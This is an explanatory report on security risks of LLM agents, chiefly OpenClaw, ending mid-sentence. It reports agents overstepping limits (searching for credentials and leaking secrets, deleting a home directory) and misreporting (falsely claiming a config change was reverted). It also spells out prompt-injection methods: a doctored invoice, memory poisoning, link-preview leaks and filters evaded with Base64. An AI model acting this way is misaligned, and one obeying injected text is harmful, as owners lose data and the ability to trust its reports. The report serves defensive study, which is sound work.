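# Four classes of risk in LLM agents: prompt injection, misoperation, supply-chain compromise and deployment vulnerabilities

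## Agents that act on real systems, and the four classes of risk

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects such a model to tools and runs it in a loop, so that some of the text turns into actions such as opening a web page, editing a file, sending an email or running a command. A chatbot can give bad advice, but a person still has to act on it. An agent acts with whatever access its owner has given it, so a mistake or a manipulation can directly affect the owner's files and accounts.

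Much of the security writing of 2026 concerns one agent, OpenClaw. It is open-source software that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed it, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, as The Hacker News, a security news site, notes. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025 in its *Case Study* (2026) and says people use the agent to compile research from several websites, draft emails, coordinate schedules and answer customers' messages.

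### The agent loop

Most of what follows depends on the agent loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it for developers in *How the agent loop works*, and OpenClaw's loop has the same basic structure.

1. A request comes in.
2. The program around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will work from: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far.
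3. The model produces output. This is either a plain reply or a structured request to use a tool.
4. The program runs the tool. The model itself never touches the file or the mailbox.
5. The program adds the tool's result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool request in it.

In Anthropic's worked example, an agent is asked in one sentence to fix failing software tests. In the first round it runs the tests and finds three failures. It then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. The task takes three rounds of tool use, with no human review in between. A bigger job can chain dozens of calls, and Anthropic's toolkit has no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer sets one.

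Security people start to worry at the fifth step. Once the agent opens a supplier's email, the text sits in the same context as the owner's request. Developers label where each piece of text came from, but the model processes it all together. In Anthropic's toolkit, a tool's result returns to the model in a "user message", the same type of message used for what the person types mid-task, though the content inside differs.

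*Tools* are the functions that the program will run when the model requests them. Without them, the model can only write text. *Memory* is what carries over between sessions. In OpenClaw, it consists of plain text files on disk, some of which the program loads when a session starts, so a note from Monday can affect what the agent does on Friday. OpenClaw's developers warn in their guide to memory that it does not enforce policy. A note telling the agent to ask before deleting anything is only text, and no mechanism blocks a deletion if the agent ignores the note.

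*Extensions* are third-party additions that give an agent new abilities. One common kind is the skill, a set of written instructions, often with scripts attached. Another is the MCP server, a program that offers tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, along with descriptions that the model reads. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes OpenClaw's skills as packages with "broad local system access" and its marketplace, ClawHub, as a critical link in the supply chain. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the program also inserts skills into the prompt, so installing one changes what the model reads as well as what the computer can run.

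The *gateway* is the service that receives messages and commands and passes them to the agent. In OpenClaw, it is a single long-running process that holds all the chat connections. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, as OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains. An owner who wants to reach it from elsewhere has to set that up, preferably through a private network or an encrypted tunnel.

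*Privileges*, finally, are what the agent's accounts and the operating system allow it to do. OpenClaw has wide privileges. Its developers' *Security trust model* lists running arbitrary commands, reading and writing files, accessing the network and, once the owner connects a chat channel, messaging anyone. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority. By default, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for an assistant with one trusted operator. They also say that most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

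### Four properties in one loop

A small firm might use an agent to file its invoices. Every morning the agent opens the shared mailbox, saves each invoice to the right supplier's folder, adds a line to a payments spreadsheet and replies to confirm that the invoice has arrived. It uses a skill from a public marketplace to extract the figures from PDF attachments. The owner runs the agent on the office computer under her own login and sends it requests from her phone. Her login also gives the agent access to the customer file on the same disk, which contains names, addresses and bank details, although she never decided to grant that access.

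In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a software-engineering paper, Li, Li and Li argue that agents of this sort are insecure by default because they combine four properties: they take in untrusted input (anyone can email the firm), continue autonomously from one step to the next, are extensible, and have privileged access to the system they run on. They argue that each property is manageable on its own, but that combining all four in one loop is destabilising.

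A comparison with older software makes the argument plausible. A mail program displays strangers' text all day, but that text doesn't determine what the program does next. A backup program runs unattended with access to every file on the disk, but nobody can redirect it by sending it a written request. A word processor accepts plug-ins, but it mostly acts only when someone types. The invoice agent combines exposure to strangers' text, unattended operation with broad access, and plug-ins, and a sentence in an email can become a step in its plan.

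Privileged access makes every kind of failure more damaging, so it doesn't belong to any one class of risk. The other three properties can each be paired with a class: untrusted input with injected instructions, autonomy with the agent's own mistakes, and extensibility with hostile add-ons. If the firm could limit the agent to reading trusted mail, that would remove most of the opportunity for injection, but the agent would be just as able to misunderstand the owner.

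*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) applies a similar idea, the "Rule of Two", to the same software. Under this rule, an agent should satisfy at most two of three conditions: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. OpenClaw meets all three by design, and so does the invoice agent, which reads strangers' mail, can open the customer file and can send replies. Unlike the four properties, the rule gives a designer a threshold to check. But it has no separate condition for extensions. It covers a malicious skill only if one treats the skill as untrusted input, and people who install a skill have usually decided to trust it.

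### Where the four classes come from

On 10 March 2026, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC) issued an alert about OpenClaw. The agency called the software's default security configuration "extremely fragile", in China Daily's (2026) translation, and warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control.

The state broadcaster CGTN lists the agency's four risks. Hidden instructions in a web page could trick the agent into leaking system keys. The agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. Malicious plugins could steal keys or install backdoors. Attackers could also exploit the medium- and high-risk vulnerabilities that researchers had already disclosed in OpenClaw. The agency warned that individuals could lose anything from photos and chat records to payment details,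 and that whole systems at finance and energy companies could go down. It said that improper installation and use had already caused serious problems, but the press accounts give no count of them, so the alert is better evidence of the agency's concerns than of how often such problems occurred.

The alert came during a boom in OpenClaw use. The next day, Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that Tencent, Moonshot AI and Minimax offered one-click deployment, and that a development zone in Hefei was offering up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in computing vouchers for OpenClaw projects. Banks, meanwhile, were keeping such agents off their internal networks. On 22 March, CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association of China followed the alert with joint safety guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers.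 Cui (2026) noted in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that many installations were still directly exposed to the public internet.

The paper by Li, Li and Li appeared within days of the alert. Its references include code repositories that the authors consulted on 13 March, three days after the alert. Its four classes closely match the agency's four risks, but its reference list does not include the advisory, and nothing in the paper shows that one list derives from the other. Two groups looking at the same software in the same fortnight could well have reached the same four headings.

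The two lists also match a little less closely than their headings suggest. CNCERT/CC listed disclosed vulnerabilities as its fourth item and criticized weak default settings as a problem with the product as a whole, while Li, Li and Li put software flaws and insecure configuration in one class. The agency described misoperation as misunderstood commands. Li, Li and Li extend it to "overautonomy", which seems to mean that an agent goes further than its user wanted.

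The paper is a synthesis that offers a taxonomy, a set of engineering principles matched to it, and a research agenda. It contains no experiment that tests whether the classes sort real failures cleanly or whether the principles reduce those failures. Such a test would need benchmark infrastructure, which is the first item on the agenda. The agreement between the two lists is therefore some evidence that the headings come naturally to people who study these systems, but it doesn't validate the taxonomy.

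Other sources classify these risks differently. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) uses seven categories. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) lists five: unpatched vulnerabilities, weak access controls, exposure of sensitive data, malicious skills, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile notes in an agent's memory. The list omits misoperation, although the agency also advises human approval before irreversible actions, which guards against it.

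### The same loss through each class

Suppose the invoice firm's customer file ends up with a stranger. Each of the four classes could get it there.

**Prompt injection** happens when an agent follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction, against or beyond what its user asked. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads while working, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. For example, the agent receives a message that looks like an ordinary invoice but contains an instruction, perhaps in lettering too faint for a person to notice, for whoever processes it to attach the customer file to the reply. The agent then attaches the file to the reply it was already going to send.

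**Misoperation** is harm from an agent's own misreading of a goal or situation, with no attacker involved. The owner asks the agent to send this month's records to the accountant. She means the payments spreadsheet. The agent takes "records" to mean the customer file, finds two contacts with similar names and picks the wrong one. Every email in the mailbox was honest, and so was the request. (CNCERT/CC's own example was deletion, which would be a loss of customer records in the other sense.)

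**Extension supply-chain risk** covers hostile code or instructions that reach an agent through its extensions, their dependencies or their updates. In this version, the PDF skill extracts the figures correctly, but a script inside it also copies documents from the disk to an outside server. The model may never make a bad choice, because the script copies the documents while the agent carries out a sensible step. Li, Li and Li say that extensions enlarge the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all behave correctly for a system to be secure. By installing the skill, the owner made the system's security depend on the skill's publisher too.

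**A deployment vulnerability** is an ordinary software or configuration weakness in the system that runs the agent, such as an exposed port, missing authentication or weak isolation. For example, the owner opens the gateway to the internet so she can reach the agent from home, and turns off the password check because it is inconvenient. A stranger finds the gateway and asks for the customer file, and the agent sends it. The stranger doesn't have to trick the model, because the request arrives through the same channel as the owner's requests.

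Liao and Chen repeat a story of roughly this last kind. A developer wrote on social media that a friend, while coding with OpenClaw, had exposed a browser to the public internet through remote-desktop software. A few days later, fraudulent charges nearly maxed out the friend's credit card. The story is third-hand and only the timing links the two events, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence.

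The file and the damage are the same in all four cases. The classes sort failures by how they began because each kind needs a different repair. A password on the gateway would have stopped the stranger but would not have helped in the accountant's case. OpenClaw's developers make one of these distinctions when they handle bug reports. They close reports of prompt injection unless the attack bypasses a policy, authentication or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). They treat a manipulated model as something the system's design should account for, and use the word "vulnerability" only when a barrier has been bypassed.

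The classes can overlap, though. Because skills go into the prompt, a hostile skill without any hostile code may still deliver a prompt injection through a single sentence in its instructions. Still, each stage of the invoice agent's work is most directly exposed to one class of risk.

| Stage | In the invoice agent | Class that most directly enters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an extension | The owner installs the PDF skill and, later, its updates | Extension supply-chain risk |
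| Intake | A request reaches the gateway | Deployment vulnerability |
| Context assembly | The program loads standing instructions, skills and memory | Extension supply-chain risk |
| Choice of action | The model picks a file, a recipient, a next step | Misoperation |
| Tool execution | The program opens, saves and sends under the owner's login | Deployment vulnerability |
| Return of the result | The text of a supplier's email enters the context | Prompt injection |
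| Persistence | The agent writes notes for later sessions | Prompt injection |

Some of these placements are debatable. Tool execution could go under any class, since every bad outcome in the example except the skill's own copying passes through a tool call. It sits with deployment because isolation and account permissions determine what a bad call can reach. Persistence is there because an injected instruction saved in a note can last longer than the email that carried it. As a partial defence, OpenClaw's automatic process for promoting material into long-term memory excludes anything from untrusted sources. But the agent also keeps daily notes, and the program loads today's and yesterday's when the user starts a fresh session. An injected instruction saved on Monday afternoon could therefore still be in the context on Tuesday morning, when the agent opens the mail again.

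## How prompt injection takes over an agent

A sentence in a supplier's email can redirect the invoice agent because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. Before the model runs, software converts all the text into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The labels that distinguish the owner's request from the email are also tokens in that sequence. In training, the model learns to give more weight to text after some labels than after others, but no mechanism enforces this.

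Older software had a similar flaw. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can write part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Language models have no equally clean fix, because a model has to understand a text to work with it. To summarise a complaint that ends "refund me today", an agent must understand the demand without acting on it.

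Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 78 papers on attacks and defences. They trace the problem to this missing separation of privileges and call the mechanism inside the model "attention competition". When a model processes a token, it scores the tokens it has read so far for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A token with score *s* gets the weight *e*^*s* divided by the sum of *e*^*s* over all the tokens. The weights determine how much each token contributes to what comes next, and the formula has no term for who wrote a token. Because the total is fixed, weight given to a planted sentence reduces the share left for everything else, including the owner's instructions. The model repeats this calculation many times in parallel, so one such shift doesn't determine the output, but enough of them can.

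### Whose instructions the attacker overrides

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests against jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the instructions of whoever built the product, for instance by talking a shop's chatbot into a discount. In an indirect injection, the instructions come from a third party, and the user has done nothing wrong.

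Jailbreaks aim to elicit forbidden content, but an injected instruction may ask for a usually harmless action, such as attaching a file to an email. The agent's user might well ask for the same thing. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests hasn't necessarily learned to refuse this one, because the only problem is that it comes from an attacker. Attackers also combine the two methods, using jailbreak techniques to disguise instructions they plant in web pages.

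Direct injection now rarely works in OpenAI's own tests, where GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts. A developer's instructions always outrank a user's, and a model can learn that ranking. Indirect injection is harder to judge because the user has asked the agent to use the document that contains the attack.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Until then, most discussion had concerned what a user might type. They showed that an attacker can plant instructions in outside content that an application is likely to retrieve, without ever contacting the application. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, and compared the effect to running an attacker's code. They also anticipated data theft and instructions that spread from one system to the next.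 Researchers have since moved in this direction. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 20 study indirect injection and 17 study direct injection.

### One injection, from email to theft

The invoice firm's loss through a doctored invoice breaks down into five steps.

1. **Planting.** The attacker emails the firm a PDF invoice with a hidden paragraph for the agent. This takes the firm's email address and nothing else.
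2. **Retrieval.** The next morning the agent opens the mailbox, as its owner asked. The tool returns the text of the invoice, and the program adds it to the context.
3. **Changed plan.** Until now the likeliest next action was to save the invoice. The context now also contains a plausible reason to do something more, such as a forged exchange in which the owner agrees to send this supplier the customer list. The model's next output includes that step.
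4. **Tool call.** The model requests the customer file, and then requests a reply with the file attached. The program checks that both tools exist and that the requests are well formed. The operating system checks the login, which is the owner's.
5. **Data leaving.** The reply goes out in the same thread as the usual confirmation. The agent files the remaining invoices and reports that the morning's post is done.

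The model makes a mistake only at step 3. At every other step, the components work as their developers intended, so an ordinary activity log shows an agent reading a file and answering an email.

Attacks succeed far more often when the harmful goal is disguised, as in step 3. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful goals in plain words, and almost all the agents refused almost every time. When the same goals were wrapped in a convincing story, success rates rose to between 18% and 56%, depending on the agent. One attack used a forged email thread that implied the user's approval, and the agent sent out confidential customer data.

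Another of their attacks spread the instruction over three places. An email added an item to a to-do list to update an emergency contact, and a Slack message added another to send that contact a deposit. A calendar note then instructed the agent to work through the list. Each looked like an ordinary message or note, but together they led the agent to send money to the attacker. OpenAI has made a similar observation. In March 2026, The Hacker News quoted the company as saying that injections had moved beyond planted commands and now borrowed from social engineering, the craft of deceiving people.

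An agent may also refuse too late. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built on OpenAI's and Google's toolkits carry out a harmful action and then decline to do it, so anyone who read only the final message would think the defence had worked. They suspect that these toolkits encourage the model to request several actions in one batch, without pausing to consider what each will do.

### Leaks without a click, and instructions that wait

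The theft in the example used the agent's permission to send email, but removing that permission would have left other ways to leak data. In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak from OpenClaw that needs only an ordinary chat reply, and The Hacker News described it alongside the CNCERT/CC alert. Apps such as Telegram and Discord fetch the page behind any link in a message to show a preview. An injected instruction gets the agent to write a link to the attacker's domain with private data in the address, and the app sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the page.

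The owner of the invoice agent, who chats with it from her phone, wouldn't have to tap anything. The preview feature may already have sent the request by the time she sees the message. PromptArmor's research demonstration proves that this route exists, but not that thieves have used it. It also shows how hard it is to list every way data can leave a system, since someone setting up a chat channel would be unlikely to think of the preview feature as a way to send files.

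Text that an agent saves in its notes one day can still be in its context the next, and it needn't look like an instruction. Suppose a paragraph planted in an email only states, as a fact worth remembering, that a supplier's statements always go out with the current customer list. Once saved, this looks like the agent's own record, perhaps with no trace of the email, and the agent follows what looks like the firm's standard practice.

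Once an agent saves an injected instruction to memory, a filter on incoming mail no longer helps, because the agent now reads the instruction from the firm's own disk. An owner who investigates a leak by reading that day's mail will also find nothing wrong, because the instruction arrived earlier. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and warn that a contaminated memory entry can affect an agent's later decisions and even other agents that work with it. They want systems to record where each piece of stored information came from, so that a program could at least trust a note from a stranger's email less than one from the owner.

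They also found that research has concentrated on attacks that take effect immediately. Most benchmarks test whether an injection works within a short task, and few follow an agent over days. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence of how often delayed attacks succeed.

### How often injection works in tests

Published success rates for prompt injection range from under 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because studies differ in the attacker, the target and the number of attempts allowed.

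Chen and colleagues built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, so that attacks could run to the end without hurting anyone. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent based on GPT-5.1, with feedback on every failure. The team selected from the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against other agents, in 1,998 indirect tasks. A program then inspected the simulated service to see whether, say, money had actually moved. These attacks are stronger than average, since the failures had dropped out. They are also weaker than what a determined attacker would use, since nobody adjusted them to the new target. (The paper also gives rates for "direct" attacks, but there the user deliberately misuses the agent, which is closer to jailbreaking.)

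OpenAI runs its internal tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks, and reports the average share of single attempts that its models resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the earlier results, for the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also used Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, for an outside check. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 "arenas" and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed.

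In February 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection success rates for several kinds of agent, with and without extra safeguards, and VentureBeat reported how the rates rose with the number of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cited a figure for coding agents under adaptive attack from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence. In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that model its most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

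| Reported by | Attacker | Target | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Attacks refined on a GPT-5.1 agent | OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | One prepared attack per task | 17.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same attacks | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | One prepared attack per task | 25.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same attacks | Google's agent toolkit with Gemini 3 Pro | One prepared attack per task | 55.7% |
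| TechRepublic | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| OpenAI | Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic's tests | Claude, February 2026, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
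| VentureBeat | Anthropic's tests | Claude, February 2026, safeguards off | By the 200th | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic's tests | Claude, February 2026, safeguards on | By the 200th | 57.1% |
| Digital Applied | Adaptive attacks | Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

OpenAI's results are the most useful to compare because the company ran both tests on the same two models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold on GPT-Red's attacks and about threefold on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap arises because one test gives the attacker fifteen tries and the other gives only one. But OpenAI also trained Astra to resist GPT-Red-style attacks, so the internal test partly measures how well Astra learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against unfamiliar attackers.

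Anthropic's figures don't form a trend, because the 0.41% is for coding agents, while the February figures are for one of several settings it tested separately. The proper comparison for Fable 5 is Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 2.09% on the same coding test.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the program that runs the model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two programs, and indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's toolkit and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Switching to OpenClaw lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by only two percentage points. The kind of task matters too. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate in the study, below Claude Code, which the paper's text calls the most robust agent. But its rate ranged from zero on macOS tasks to 42.4% on "workflow" tasks, the group that seems closest to the invoice agent's job. The researchers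 found that email, chat and calendars were the easiest places to attack, and that payment and shopping services were among the harder ones.

These percentages are not the chance that a given firm will lose data, because that depends on how often someone attacks it, which a laboratory test can't measure.

### Attacks in the wild

People plant such text outside the laboratory too. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research preprints, by authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. Some authors had hidden the instructions in white text or tiny type. The Hacker News lists other uses of the technique: getting past AI systems that review advertisements, influencing hiring decisions, raising a page in search results and suppressing bad reviews.

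In all these cases the attacker wants to influence a judgement. The cases show that the planting and retrieval steps work on the open internet and that people with something to gain will try them, but they don't show an agent handing over files. The literature claims more about that kind of harm than it documents. Chen and colleagues write that a growing number of real incidents involve leaked keys, deleted data and unauthorised transactions, but they don't describe any of them at that point. Ling and colleagues say the risks are already visible in deployed systems, and support this with experiments and developers' own risk documents.

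Few thefts by prompt injection are well documented, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. After a successful injection, the email that carries the data out looks ordinary because it comes from the right account and was sent by software with permission to send it. The victim may never learn why the data got out.

### Training and filters

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI does this by repeatedly attacking the model with GPT-Red and rewarding it for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. Other teams fine-tune models to take instructions only from a marked part of the input, or to prefer the answer that ignores the planted text. Training adds no overhead for the user at run time and protects every product built on the model. Astra's results show that it can help a lot. But it only makes the model more likely to resist and doesn't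 guarantee that it will, and an attacker who can send an email every day needs only one to work.

Filters inspect text before the model acts on it. Some developers ask a second language model whether a document contains instructions, and others use a small, fast classifier. A few check inside the main model for the shift of attention described above, from the trusted instructions to the document. A related approach keeps the text but changes the prompt around it, by using stronger delimiters or repeating the user's request after the untrusted part.

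An attacker can get past a filter by changing the form of the text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that encode instructions in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), draw them in ASCII art or hide them in the layout of a file. The three-part attack with the to-do list is even harder to filter, because no single message in it contains anything for a filter to catch. A stricter filter soon starts to block legitimate mail, since business emails are full of instructions, such as a supplier's request to "Please send the signed copy to our new address."

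Only six of the 41 defence papers in the survey describe ways to pick out a suspicious passage within a longer message. The rest work on larger units, and some reject the whole task once they detect an attack. If a firm used one of these defences on an agent that processes invoices, any stranger could stop the processing by sending an easily detected injection. No defence in the survey protects against attacks that aim only to stop the agent from working.

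### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stronger approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and limit what it can then change. The best-known design is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), which uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

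If the invoice firm used CaMeL, the program would extract the supplier, amount and account number from each new invoice, save the file, add a line to the spreadsheet and send the standard confirmation. The planted paragraph would reach only the model that extracts values. That model might return a wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step, and no step in the program opens the customer file.

The wrong amount is still a problem, and so is a wrong account number, which could cost the firm more than the customer list would. A rule can help, for instance by refusing any account number that differs from the one on record, but someone has to think of the rule and write it.

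Designs of this kind also struggle when the agent must read something before it can know its next step. If the owner says "deal with whatever came in overnight", the planning model has almost nothing to plan with. By the survey's count, 34 of the 41 defences can't handle such tasks on their own, because they treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of direction. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness. The user's request spells out most benchmark tasks in full, so a defence can score well by ignoring everything else.

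To expose the cost, they built a benchmark, AgentPI, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Its five attacks translate easily to the invoice agent:

- **Action switching:** the agent sends a file when it should have saved one.
- **Parameter manipulation:** it uses the right tool with the attacker's account number.
- **Branch divergence:** the owner wants to see any invoice over a certain sum, and planted text makes the agent treat a large invoice as a small one.
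- **Reasoning corruption:** the agent picks the wrong figure when it compares or adds up amounts.
- **Delegation exploitation:** the owner asks the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's document, and the document contains one step too many.

They tested eight defences on it. Four changed only the prompt text, which added almost no overhead but barely reduced the attacks. The other four controlled the agent's tools or checked its actions. Two of these, Progent and Melon, brought action switching and delegation exploitation close to zero. Progent enforces a written policy on what the agent may do. Melon runs the agent again with the user's request masked and attributes any tool call that appears in both runs to the retrieved text.

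Against the other three attacks, neither did much better than no defence. In those attacks, the agent uses a permitted tool in a normal way and only its reason for doing so is corrupt, so checking the action does not reveal the attack.

The defences also made the agent slower or less useful. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, roughly tripled the running time, and Melon nearly doubled it. All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The blind spot is likely to persist with better models, though, because it comes from what the defences inspect.

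### Rules about dangerous combinations

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advised people to remove at least one part. Following this advice doesn't require anyone to detect an attack. For example, an agent that can't access private data can't leak it, even after reading a hostile email.

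The invoice firm's agent has to read untrusted content because its job is to handle email from strangers. The owner could remove its access to the customer file, which it never needed. Or she could split the work between two agents, so that one reads the email and passes on only figures in a fixed format, and the other handles the replies without ever seeing an email.

The rule depends on spotting every part of the combination, and the link preview shows how easily someone can miss an outside channel. It also covers only data theft, so it misses an injected instruction to delete the month's invoices, which needs neither private data nor an outside channel. The "Rule of Two" handles that case better because it counts the power to change things as a separate risk. The practical objection to both rules is that people want agents because one assistant can read the mail, look things up and answer.

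### When the attacker moves second

Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but real attackers can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

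The 12 defences included prompting methods, trained models, filters and Melon, which did comparatively well in the AgentPI tests. The result casts doubt on a good deal of the published evidence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey use automated search to build attacks, but all five established benchmarks they examined rely on fixed templates. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark mainly shows that a defence recognises the templates.

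AI companies have since changed how they train and test their models. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training, and Anthropic's coding figure for Fable 5 comes from adaptive attacks. In February, Anthropic also published success rates by number of attempts, which gives a more accurate picture of the risk because it shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker. These changes address the criticism, and the rates have fallen. But the developers chose the attackers and the time limits, and an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would still be poor for a security control.

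CaMeL was not among the 12. Its protection comes from the program around the model, so an adaptive attacker gains little by finding more persuasive wording. The attacker would have to find a gap in the rules or do damage through the values the agent is supposed to read. Such a design may be hard to combine with training and filters. Ling and colleagues found that existing defences are "weakly compositional", meaning that each is a useful building block but they don't yet fit together into one dependable system.

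## How misoperation does damage without an attacker

The defences against injected text would not help the invoice firm if its agent misunderstood the owner. Li and colleagues trace this kind of harm to agents that turn underspecified, ambiguous or partly observed requests into irreversible actions.

### From a vague request to a permanent loss

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user rushing out of the door asks the agent to clean up a folder of data exported from a team's accounts. The user wants the agent to delete the large files causing lag, apply the "new default configuration" to the remaining files, and leave a short report.

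The request doesn't specify which large files matter. The folder can contain caches and duplicate exports that nobody would miss, but also archives and account backups, so the agent has to infer how much to delete. If it treats size as a sign that a file is disposable, it is relying on a false assumption. The configuration is even vaguer. The user supplies no template or list of settings, so the agent can comply only by guessing.

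The outcome then depends on the software around the model. The agent can run any command in its workspace, so it can delete the backups even though the job only calls for deleting caches. Files deleted from the command line usually bypass the recycle bin, so if the account backups were among them, the user may have nothing to restore from. The agent will also report the deletion as a clean-up, because it is relying on the same false assumption.

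A clearer request, a look inside the files, narrower permissions, a recycle bin or a copy kept elsewhere would each prevent or reduce the loss.

In an audit of 34 cases, OpenClaw failed every test with ambiguous instructions. It filled in missing details with unsupported assumptions and took high-impact actions, such as broad deletions, without asking first. Across the whole audit, it behaved safely in 58.9% of cases. Judging from the published pass rates, only six cases seem to have involved ambiguous instructions. Six failures out of six would happen about one time in twenty even if the true failure rate were 60%, and the researchers had designed these cases as traps. They also tested only one model, MiniMax M2.1, so the result is a poor forecast for the agents of late 2026.

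In the same audit, the researchers tested the agent for hallucinations (made-up facts or tool results) on more than 50 additional tasks with explicit instructions and found none. These tasks were also short and simple, so vagueness may not fully explain why the agent did worse on vague requests, but an agent's good record on clear requests is evidently a poor guide to how it handles vague ones.

### Misread intent, misread state, growing scope and persistence

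An agent can misread intent even when its facts are right. When the invoice firm's owner asked for "records" to go to the accountant, the agent correctly located the customer file, but that was not the file the owner meant. A more precise request would have prevented the mistake, as would a clarifying question from the agent.

An agent can misread the state of the system it is working on even when the request is clear. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of checking the live code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. Rewording the request wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed to look at the code.

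An agent can also widen the scope of a task while working on it, often because it treats removing an obstacle as part of the job. In another of their cases, a developer asked an agent to debug a web service returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and put them in a test request, so they ended up in an outside service's logs. Li and colleagues call this "authority drift". Each step was a plausible response to the one before, but the developer never approved putting the secrets in the request.

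An agent that keeps acting after an error can turn a small loss into a large one. An agent in the same collection detected a process that was overloading the computer, then made the problem worse by starting more background servers. Another changed a configuration file against the user's explicit instructions, then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that reportedly mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error.

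These kinds of mistakes often occur together. An agent that has misread the state of a system will run into unexpected obstacles, and may go beyond its assigned task to get past them.

### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of a harmful error, and the errors are independent. The chance that *n* steps all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one harmful error is
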